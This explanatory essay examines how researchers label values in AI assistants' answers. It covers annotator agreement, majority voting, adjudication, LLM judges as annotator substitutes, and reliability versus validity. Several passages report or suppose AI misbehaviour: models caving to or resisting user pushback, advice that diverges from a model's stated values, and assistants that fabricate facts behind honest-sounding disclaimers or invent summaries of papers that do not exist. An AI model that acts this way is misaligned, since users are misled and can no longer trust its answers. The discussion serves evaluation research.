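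Some of the rejected answers may not have been slips, because an annotator who reads three other explanations can be persuaded by them. The method is also slow, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or five minutes per item. A study of value labels could reserve it for texts on which annotators disagree, plus a random sample of the others.

Some texts that everyone agrees on are also worth including, because people can choose the same label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found such cases in about 13% of its data, which came from the same kind of task.

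Justifications can also show whether annotators noticed more than one reading of a text, which they often don't. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of their responses. Much of the variation came from people who each had a clear but different answer. So even if annotators can tick both "financial prudence" and "personal autonomy", many will tick only the one they thought of first.

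### How much people differ about values

*Whose Values?*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (ICWSM 2026), is the largest of these studies to deal with values directly. The researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other participants annotate 5,211 of them. Each annotator rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and a typical post had six raters.

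To save time, participants started with broad groups of values and looked at the individual values only in groups they considered relevant, so one early choice could decide several ratings. Before they began, they worked through four practice posts and took a qualification test with four more. They needed to get at least two of the four right to pass. This threshold was low, because if each question were yes or no, someone guessing would pass 69% of the time.

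For each post, the researchers used a rank correlation to compare people's ratings of the 19 values. They made the same comparison with ratings from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, before and after adapting it to the task.

| An individual's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unadapted | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
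| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on high-consensus posts | 0.294 |
| Predictions personalised for that individual | 0.334 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on the average ratings of the 600 posts, out of 1,000, that raters agreed on most. For the personalised predictions, each participant also answered 25 questions about how strongly a given post expressed a given value. The researchers chose these questions because people in an earlier trial had disagreed about them in revealing ways. A separate statistical model for each value then combined the participant's answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings.

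The correlations are very low, but the researchers warn that these figures understate agreement when most ratings are zero. If two people each rate a post 1 on a single value and 0 on the other eighteen, but choose different values for the 1, they match on 17 of the 19 values, yet their rank correlation is about −0.06. If both give only zeros, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the study leaves the post out. The researchers therefore advise using the figures only to compare methods.

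The fine-tuned model predicted an individual's ratings better than another person's ratings did, and about as well as the average rating from eight or more people. The model had learned to predict averages, which smooth out individual quirks and mistakes, so this result doesn't mean that it understood the posts better than a person did.

The researchers conclude that many posts have no single correct value label. Low agreement alone is weak evidence for this, since the participants had little training and nobody rated the same posts twice. The improvement from 0.294 to 0.334 is better evidence, because it shows that a person's answers to 25 questions helped predict how they would rate other posts. Those answers couldn't have helped if people disagreed only because of random mistakes. The improvement is small, though, so much of the disagreement remains unexplained.

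For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, personal security, societal security, self-direction in thought, and self-direction in action. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If that also happens with AI answers, annotators who all prize achievement could see it throughout a dataset and agree with each other about it.

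In their comments, two participants interpreted a post about a football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher differently. One took it to be about caring and dependability because the player thanked someone who had supported him, while the other saw a story about his success. Both had read it correctly, but a rule that allowed only one value per post would have counted one of them as wrong.

Political groups also differed. For example, Republicans were more likely to see humility and hedonism. But group membership may not explain most disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels may depend largely on how individuals respond to particular items, and that annotators' characteristics alone explained less of it.

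### Turning several verdicts into one label

Most datasets end up with one label per item, even when annotators disagree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that had to combine several people's labels, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had someone, often an expert, decide the label for each item. Another 46% described their method unclearly or not at all.

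The choice can change a result dramatically. Suppose three annotators work independently and each accepts a label with probability 0.85. The probability of acceptance is

all three accept: 0.85³ = 61%
at least two accept: 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 94%
at least one accepts: 1 − 0.15³ = 99.7%.

Which rule is most accurate also depends on how often annotators accept wrong labels. Suppose they accept 85% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, and 80% of the extractor's labels are correct.

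| Rule | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Measured precision | Accepted labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 61% | 3% | 50% | 99% |
| At least two | 94% | 22% | 79% | 95% |
| At least one | 99.7% | 66% | 93% | 86% |

The majority rule comes closest to the true precision of 80%, partly because its mistakes happen to nearly cancel out. Out of every 100 labels, it rejects about five correct ones and accepts about four wrong ones. Requiring unanimity greatly underestimates the extractor's precision, but it would be the best rule for selecting training data, provided the developer can accept losing 39% of the good examples. Accepting a label if any annotator ticks it makes sense for finding candidates that someone will check again.

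Real annotators are rarely independent, because they tend to find the same texts easy or hard. If all three always gave the same verdict, each rule would produce 85% in the first calculation. Arora and colleagues' annotators were between independence and complete agreement. At least one ticked the target for 77% of answers, and all three did for about 42%. Independent annotators with equal chances on every answer would all have ticked it for about 6%.

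Majority votes work badly for free-form labels. If three people write "honesty", "openness" and "candour", none of the labels has a majority. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a similar problem with panels of language models that looked for faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. The models seldom picked exactly the same step, so majority voting found only 38–63% of the faults, although 86–93% of those it reported were real. Pooling every model's findings worked much better. Deliberation did better than pooling on four of the six panels and worse on two. People may behave differently, but a researcher should at least match synonyms before counting votes.

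### Discussion and further annotators

Discussion is good for catching slips. For example, one annotator might point out a repayment date that the other missed, leading the second to add the label "accountability". Discussion can also expose a missing rule. But if annotators understand empathy differently, discussion may only show who argues better. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that successful deliberation can depend on whether participants know how to argue effectively and collaboratively, and on who is grouped with whom.

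For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a project on detecting suicide risk in counselling texts, three annotators settled disagreements by majority vote and discussed cases in which all three labels differed. If Fleiss' kappa for a batch was below 0.6, they had to revise the batch until it rose above that. This may well have improved the labels, but because every batch had to pass 0.6, the kappa before any revision would better indicate how clear the task was.

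Another option is to bring in a further annotator, often an expert, whose decision is final. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this on disputed passages in a study of factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 passages, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203. Krippendorff's alpha for the medical experts was only 0.05, partly because they judged most passages to contain an error. Cecil and Freedman advise treating such rulings as another perspective and not as the final truth. If experts disagree this often about medical facts, one expert's ruling is unlikely to resolve a disagreement about empathy.

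Adjudication also usually covers only items on which annotators disagreed. If both annotators miss "family harmony" in the loan conversation, the omission never reaches an adjudicator. Cecil and Freedman therefore added 389 passages in which only a language model had reported an error. Adjudicators confirmed many errors that the first annotators had missed, though the model also missed some that people had caught. Adjudicators could likewise check value labels that only the extractor produced, as long as distractors keep them from simply approving those labels.

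### Adding annotators and removing disputed items

When annotators disagree often, a researcher may be tempted to hire new ones or drop the difficult items. Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) appear to have done both in *COBIAS*, a study of how context changes the meaning of stereotyped statements. GPT-3.5 had marked places in 3,614 statements where someone could add context, and three annotators judged whether these places were suitable, answering yes or no.

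Agreement was slightly worse than chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.08). Interviews showed that the annotators had used different rules. As the researchers interpreted it, one required the added context to be realistic, another required only a correct sentence, and the third required the new statement to follow strictly from the original. The second annotator said yes 95.8% of the time. The published counts imply that the other two said yes about 43% of the time on average.

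This difference in strictness explains the negative kappa. If each annotator had labeled the statements at random, at her own rate, all three would have matched on at most 19% of them. They matched on 23%, so they agreed a little about the statements themselves.

Govil and colleagues then gave similar preparation to two annotators who worked in human-computer interaction. These two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on a sample of the data, and the researchers attribute this agreement to their shared background in computer science. The result suggests that people with similar ideas can do the task consistently, but it doesn't show that the first three annotators' labels had become more reliable, because the new kappa describes different people and a different sample. The researchers could have tested this by writing down one rule and having all five people apply it to the same statements.

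The final dataset contains 2,291 statements that "had at least 66.67% agreement". Any statement would meet that threshold, because at least two of three yes-or-no votes always match. The counts show that the researchers kept only statements with a majority of yes votes, 766 with three and 1,525 with two. Two thirds of the statements they kept were therefore disputed. One annotator nearly always said yes, so a statement usually needed only one more yes from the other two.

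Perfect agreement after removing every disputed statement isn't evidence that the labels are reliable, because the filtering guarantees it. Here, it would have left 836 statements. Three people labeling by coin toss would have agreed on more, about 900, or a quarter of the statements.

Filtering out disputed texts can also make an extractor look better than it is. Suppose an extractor is right on 95% of clear texts and 60% of disputed ones, and 40% of texts are disputed. Its accuracy is 81% on all texts and 95% after filtering, but the dataset it labels still contains disputed texts. Klie and colleagues recommend finding out why people disagree before removing anything, and they favor improving the guidelines over filtering.

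### One label or a record of the disagreement

The argument for a single label is partly practical, because a developer who builds an empathy set has to include each pair or leave it out. If the codebook defines empathy, an annotator who uses another definition has made a mistake for the purposes of that study, even if her definition is sensible. Keeping every label also preserves annotators' errors, and *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) objects that methods that train on all annotations count careless answers as opinions.

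People who want to keep disagreement reply that a single label discards information and that majority votes discard it unfairly. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that labels often vary because several answers are plausible, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes majority voting as erasing minority views. Suppose 20% of users find a type of answer condescending and everyone else finds it empathetic. The minority view wins the vote about 10% of the time with three random annotators and about 6% of the time with five, and adding more annotators lowers the chance further.

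Majority votes can also exaggerate differences between AI models. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of finding empathy in each answer from one model and a 45% chance for another model, a gap of 15 percentage points. With three independent annotators, the majority would find empathy in 65% of the first model's answers and 43% of the second's, a gap of 22 points. With very large panels, the majority would find it in nearly all of the first model's answers and hardly any of the second's.

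*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found related problems in alignment datasets, though it studied preferences between answers rather than value labels. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like an answer's length or complexity, or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the analysed cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

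Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual preference instead of the majority's. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did better. Keeping the individual labels is therefore not enough if the training method ignores how much they differ. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so an audit of its values can't show what people disagreed about most.

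How reliable a distribution is depends on how many people annotated the text. If two of three annotators find empathy in the loan conversation, the share of all potential annotators who would find it could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Three votes per text can give a decent average over a thousand texts, but they are very weak evidence about any single text.

Ivey and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates a separate label for each group of annotators, along with how often each person answers carelessly. In simulations, its estimates of how careful annotators were correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct label for everyone. But the simulations assumed that everyone in a group shares one view, which favors this method. If *Who and What?* is right about the importance of individual differences, real groups won't be so uniform.

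Predicting each person's labels, as Epstein and colleagues did, avoids that assumption. It requires calibration answers from every annotator, and someone still has to decide whose predicted labels should count. *The Consensus Trap* describes a method called jury learning, in which a developer makes this choice explicit by picking the make-up of a panel, then sees how its members would probably judge a text. For example, a developer could compare the verdicts of a panel of clinical psychologists with those of a panel of ordinary users before deciding which answers belong in an empathy set.

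Researchers can often support both training and auditing by saving each annotator's independent labels before any vote or discussion. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing these labels along with the final ones. A developer can then train only on examples that every annotator accepted, and an auditor can use the same data to report how often annotators found empathy and how much they differed.

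## What agreement does and does not show about the labels

Agreement between annotators is good evidence that they apply the codebook consistently, but almost no evidence about the character of the AI assistant being studied. If a study reports a kappa of 0.8 for the label "honesty", a reader could take it to mean four different things: that the annotators apply the codebook consistently, that the extractor applies it as they do, that the label picks out honesty, or that the assistant tends to be honest.

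### Consistency between annotators

If people label the same texts independently and mostly agree, they are applying the codebook consistently. This result applies only to those people and to texts like the ones they labelled. Published agreement figures for value labels vary widely.

The highest figure here comes from *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It uses 20 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged people to reflect on their values while they discussed a decision about public safety. Van der Veek and a second researcher independently noted which values each person expressed. They found eight in total, including privacy, safety and trust. Three small language models then did the same task.

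| Study | What people labelled | Agreement between people | Machine compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value Imprint* (Obi and colleagues) | Five annotators put 200 texts into seven categories | alpha 0.85 | people judged 84% of 500 machine labels correct |
| *Whose Values?* | Members of the public rated posts on 19 values | mean rank correlation 0.20 | 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.29 after fine-tuning |
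| Arora and colleagues | Three annotators per answer chose among four values | Jaccard overlap 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the value | precision 38% to 99% |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Two annotators judged which of ten values a text expressed, and whether it encouraged them | kappa 0.75 for presence, 0.81 for stance | kappa about 0.62 on 240 examples |
| van der Veek | Two researchers judged which of eight values appeared in 20 conversations | kappa 0.92 | kappa 0.87 to 0.90 |

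Some of the spread in agreement scores comes from the formulas used to calculate them. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, kappa is higher for stance than for presence, even though two people can't agree on a value's stance without agreeing on whether it is there. This can happen because the stance question has four possible answers instead of two, which makes chance agreement less likely. The overlap figures from Arora and colleagues aren't corrected for chance. Two people who each ticked two of the four values at random would overlap by 0.39 on average.

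But the formulas can't explain the whole gap. The two Delft researchers disagreed on only 5 of 160 yes-or-no judgments. Their agreement would still be about 0.9 as a Jaccard overlap, well above the highest score for any of the 15 values that Arora and colleagues checked.

Differences between the texts probably matter more. The Delft chatbot kept asking about values, so people had good reason to name them, whereas an assistant explaining how to hold a cello bow shows its values only indirectly. The annotators also differed in preparation. The Delft researchers knew the values well, and Obi and colleagues' annotators had discussed examples over several rounds, but the participants in *Whose Values?* had little training. They also rated every value on a seven-point scale, which gave them many more ways to disagree.

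Agreement is lower on a harder question, even for the same conversations. Van der Veek also had people and models rank the values by importance. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with the human ranking when absent values counted as tied for last place. Much of this apparent skill came from identifying which values were absent, since the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.59 when values that both sides considered absent were left out. The same change lowered the correlation between the two researchers' rankings from 0.91 to 0.80.

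No two studies in the table differ in just one respect, so the table can't show how much each feature affects agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* isolates one feature, the codebook, though for a political label rather than a value. Three annotators judged whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics and reached an alpha of about 0.27. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same people relabelled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Practice may have helped, but a rise this large suggests that the original rules caused much of the disagreement.

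High agreement between people also doesn't mean the machine's labels are right. In the check by Arora and colleagues, empathy had the lowest precision, although annotators' overlap for it (0.53) was slightly above average. Privacy had an overlap of only 0.43, but its precision was twice that of empathy.

### Is a machine good enough if it agrees like a person?

Researchers often test whether an extractor applies the codebook as people do by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. If the two are about equal, they conclude that the extractor can replace a human annotator. The argument is appealing because a researcher would accept labels from a person who agreed with the team equally well.

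*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models with three human annotators on 14 tasks. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and 12 of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the humans' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. All 12 therefore reached the human level on the tasks where people agreed least, but only some reached it where people agreed more.

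A weakness of this standard is that a vague codebook makes it easier for a machine to pass. When people judged whether speeches were emotive, their alpha was −0.02, so random labels would have agreed with theirs about as well as they agreed with each other. When the researchers clarified the codebook on adversaries' politics, several models improved along with the people, but two small ones got worse, which shows that a model can match annotators who are guessing but fall behind once they have a clear rule.

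The researchers conclude instead that people and models disagree because some texts are ambiguous, and they have good evidence for this. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched one annotator on 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on only 66% when those two disagreed. If the people's disagreements had been random slips, the models would have matched that annotator about equally often in both cases. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided people. It is therefore unreasonable to count every mismatch as the machine's mistake, but this evidence doesn't show that people and models are right about the texts on which they agree.

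The comparison can also mislead if the two agreement figures come from different sets of texts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the language model that labelled what happened to a disputed claim had a kappa of 0.52 with a human expert on 320 responses. The kappa between two experts was close, at 0.54, but it was measured on only 100 of those responses.

The two experts agreed on 69 of those 100 responses, and the machine matched their shared answer on 44.9%, or 31 of the 69. On the 31 responses where the experts disagreed, the machine can have matched at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two experts was therefore at most

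(2 × 31 + 31) / 200 = 46.5%,

compared with 69% between the experts themselves. On this question, the machine was a much worse substitute for an expert than the two kappas suggest. It did better on the study's other three questions, such as what kind of evidence a response offered, where it matched the experts' shared answers 84 to 96% of the time.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a statistical test that compares a machine's labels with people's labels on the same texts. At least three people label 50 to 100 texts. The researcher then leaves out one person, say Ana, and checks for each text whether the machine's label or Ana's is closer to the others' labels.

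Suppose the machine and Ana, one of the annotators, are equally close on 85 of 100 texts, the machine is closer on 7, and Ana is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so the machine is at least as good as Ana on 92% of texts, and Ana is at least as good as the machine on 93%. Because machine labels are cheaper, the researcher can allow the machine to be slightly worse. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the machine wins against Ana because its one-point deficit is significantly smaller than the allowance. The researcher repeats this for each annotator, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the machine if it wins against at least half of them.

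Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and counted a dataset as a success if any model passed with any of the prompting techniques. Nine datasets met this lenient standard. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used a newer test and counted each pair of model and dataset separately. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), and in 95 (47%) when the researchers used the best prompt for each model.

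The newer test doesn't require the same people to label every text, which makes it practical for large projects. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each text, replaces one with the machine's label, and recalculates agreement. By default, the machine passes if disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, rises by no more than 10%. Allowing for sampling error, this means alpha can fall from 0.60 to 0.56, or from 0.20 to 0.12, when the machine's label is included. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that people may have no shared judgment for the machine to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while failing to represent a smaller group of annotators.

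Either test would be better for value labels than comparing two kappas. But both assess whether the machine can replace one person, and an extractor usually labels an entire dataset. Suppose each of 20 annotators gets 10% of labels wrong, each in a different way, and an extractor also gets 10% wrong, always by mistaking follow-up questions for curiosity. The extractor may agree with people as well as any annotator does, yet it repeats the same mistake across the whole dataset.

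A second language model may not catch such a mistake. In the Delft thesis, the three models agreed with each other on which values were present (kappa 0.92 to 0.95) more than they agreed with the human labels. The models also wrote short summaries of what each value meant to the person. The two researchers rated 57 to 71% of summary pairs from two different models as equivalent or nearly so, compared with 38 to 46% of pairs from a model and a human. Van der Veek suspects that the models match keywords without the understanding needed to rank the values. If so, two models agree partly because they both match keywords. The models could also be better at this than people.

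### Reliability without validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results. It is valid, in the sense of construct validity, if it measures the concept it is named after. The standard view is that a label must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability is not enough.

A simple model explains why validity requires reliability. Suppose each annotator's empathy rating is the answer's true level of empathy plus random error, and that errors are independent and equally large for everyone. If the ratings of two annotators have a correlation of r, then each annotator's ratings have a correlation of √r with the true level. With r = 0.2, this is only 0.45, so one person's ratings are a poor guide. Averaging helps, because random errors partly cancel out. The average of n annotators has a reliability of

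nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average rating from six annotators has a reliability of 0.6, and its correlation with the true level rises to √0.6 = 0.77. Averages can therefore be fairly good even when agreement between individuals is low.

The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistake. Suppose two people both treat a disclaimer such as "I may be wrong about this" as proof of honesty. They label the same 100 answers. Each ticks "honesty" for 40, and they agree on 98, so their kappa is 0.96. Someone then checks the facts and finds that 15 of the 40 answers with a disclaimer contain something the assistant made up, compared with 12 of the 60 without one. The answers labeled "honesty" are therefore nearly twice as likely to contain something made up (38% against 20%). Adding more annotators with the same idea of honesty would make the label look even more trustworthy.

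A similar problem could arise with real data if someone used apologies to measure a model's willingness to change its mind. The two experts in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* agreed almost perfectly on whether a response contained an explicit apology (kappa 0.91). But across 32,340 responses from 14 models, the models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the responses with an apology and 68.1% of those without one, so an apology is only a weak sign that the model has conceded the point.

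Trying to raise agreement can make labels less valid. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives the example of counting keywords, which anyone can repeat exactly but which usually misses part of the concept. If annotators applied the label "honesty" whenever the word "honest" appeared, they would agree perfectly, but they would miss an assistant that admits a mistake in other words and wrongly label one that recommends an "honest-looking" lie.

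### Can labels be valid when people disagree?

Some researchers object that subjective labels don't need high agreement. If one user finds the loan advice empathetic and another finds it cold, both labels may validly record how each user read it. The personalised predictions in *Whose Values?* support this view because they suggest that some differences between readers are stable.

The objection is sound, but labels still need to be reliable. If a label records how one person reads a text, that person should give roughly the same label next month. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers did so only about three quarters of the time on contested texts.

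Low agreement can also mean the text doesn't contain enough evidence. When Sharma and colleagues asked three psychology experts to choose between GPT-4's labels for distorted thinking and the original human ones, the experts split almost evenly on 101 disputed texts, and their agreement was 0.20 (Fleiss' kappa). One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the others did so in 5% and 9%. Many of the texts described events and feelings without stating the person's thoughts, and a therapist would normally ask more questions before deciding which distortion was present.

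The experts' verdicts therefore can't establish that either set is valid. Sharma and colleagues instead emphasise that GPT-4 was consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 across five runs, and argue that researchers must establish reliability before assessing validity. This is reasonable, but agreement between runs of one model can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The researchers also trained classifiers on each set of labels. The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.56 at picking the main distortion in a text, compared with 0.38 for the one trained on the original labels. However, each classifier was tested against labels from the same source as its training data, so the result shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. That would also be true if GPT-4 followed a simple but wrong rule. Similarly, a classifier could learn to find every disclaimer and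 score close to 1 against the two mistaken annotators' "honesty" labels.

### Known cases and related measures

A more direct test of validity uses texts with known answers. A researcher could write one version of the loan advice that acknowledges that the woman feels torn, another that omits this, and a third that adds warm phrases but ignores her question. A valid extractor should attach "empathy" to the first version but not the second, and the "financial prudence" label should not change unless the financial advice does. If the third version also gets "empathy", the extractor is probably responding to tone. This kind of test can expose a mistake that everyone on the team shares, though the researcher still has to decide what counts as empathy, and invented texts may be easier to label than real ones.

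A valid label should also agree more with other measures of the same value than with measures of different values. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind because they tested their trained models with more than the extractor. After training on the honesty set, models that were already assistants scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This suggests that the honesty labels were related to truthfulness. But for two of the three assistant models, the average score across all 15 training sets also rose, by about 3 and 4 points, so part of the gain may be unrelated to honesty.

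The evidence for empathy is weaker. The researchers also used AnthroBench, in which a separate language model checks a model's answers for human-like behaviour, including expressions of empathy. Training Mistral-Instruct, one of the models, on any of the 15 sets made its answers more empathetic by this measure. The version trained on open-mindedness scored highest, but we would expect the version trained on empathy to do so if the "empathy" label had picked out empathy and little else. However, the researchers also instructed each version to express its target value, so the scores may not reflect the training alone.

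### Asking the person whose values they are

When the labels describe a person's values, researchers can check them by asking that person. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat about everyday life with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. They also completed a standard 57-question survey of Schwartz's 19 values, and a language model answered the same questions for them using only the chats.

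The model's answers matched the participants' exactly in 30.1% of cases and were within one point on the six-point scale in 63.6%. If both had answered at random, the figures would have been about 17% and 44%. For the 19 values, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was about 0.58. Small talk therefore gave the model some information about people's values, but not enough to replace the survey.

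Each participant then saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. With so few people, the share in a larger group could be from about 53% to 89%. One of the five who preferred the model's chart admitted misreading some survey questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that the model's chart, which showed stronger opinions, was closer to the truth. A person's own survey answers are therefore an imperfect standard too.

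Yun and colleagues also tested cases where they knew what result to expect. Language models answered personal questions in the participant's place, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers from a model told to be their opposite averaged 2.27. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, which makes the 4.83 less impressive than it would look alone. These answers may have scored this well because pleasant, general statements suit almost anyone.

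Another weakness of asking people is that a fluent explanation can change their minds. One participant had rated the importance of national security 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2, wrongly treating the subject's absence from the chats as a sign that he didn't care about it. After reading the model's explanation that this was "not really something I think about", he began to agree with it. For this reason, Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived alignment, which they measured, from actual alignment. By the end, 13 participants believed that AI can understand human values, but their belief is better evidence that the system was convincing than that it was accurate.

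Researchers have no equivalent check for the values in an AI system's own answers. They can ask the assistant whether it values honesty, but the reply is another output of the same model and may not match what the model does.

### From labelled answers to a lasting tendency

Even a perfectly valid label describes only one text. The claim that a model tends to be honest is a prediction about what it will do in other situations, including some where honesty is unwelcome. Agreement on labels makes the data behind that prediction more trustworthy, but the prediction still needs to be tested.

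*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares the values that models endorse with the values in the advice they give. Each scenario described a dilemma without naming any values. The researchers first asked a model whether advice to the person should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. The model then wrote its advice, and a separate language model used the same scale to label how the advice treated each value.

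The values the models endorsed were a poor match for the advice they gave. The four models had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would get about 0.30. Three of the four did slightly worse when they reasoned step by step before answering, with GPT-4o, for example, dropping from 0.45 to 0.42. In a separate check with GPT-4o mini, 92% of the stated preferences stayed the same when the researchers reworded the question. So a model can be very consistent about the values it endorses and still give advice that often doesn't match them.

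Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the labels. The model that labelled the advice had a kappa of about 0.62 with people, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 between the two annotators. An imperfect labeller would have found mismatches even if a model had followed its stated values perfectly. The researchers could estimate how much these errors matter by having people label a sample of the advice and recalculating the score for that sample.

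The result also depends on which text the extractor reads. When GPT-4o reasoned before giving advice, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in its reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over. An audit of the reasoning would therefore find different values from an audit of the advice, even if every label were correct.

A user's reaction can change a model's behaviour too. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in only 0.8% of responses, but when users warned that its advice could cause real harm, it left the claim unchanged 24.5 percentage points less often than usual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often than usual after the same warning. Labels for the models' first answers couldn't have revealed this difference.

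Comparisons between models can also mislead because users ask the models different things. Suppose two models both express empathy in 60% of answers to personal questions and 10% of answers about programming. If half of one model's conversations are personal and half are about programming, it expresses empathy in 35% of its answers. If 10% of the other model's conversations are personal and 90% are about programming, it expresses empathy in 15%. The difference comes entirely from what users ask. To compare the models' own tendencies, a researcher has to give both the same prompts, word each prompt in several ways, and run each version more than once.

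The strongest evidence would be a successful prediction about behaviour that the extractor hasn't labelled. Suppose one model gets the "honesty" label twice as often as another. A researcher could ask both to summarise scientific papers that don't exist and count how often each invents a summary instead of saying it can't find the paper. If the first model invents fewer summaries, and also does better on other tests of honesty, the labels probably reflect a real tendency. If it invents just as many, the labels may only reflect that it talks about honesty more.
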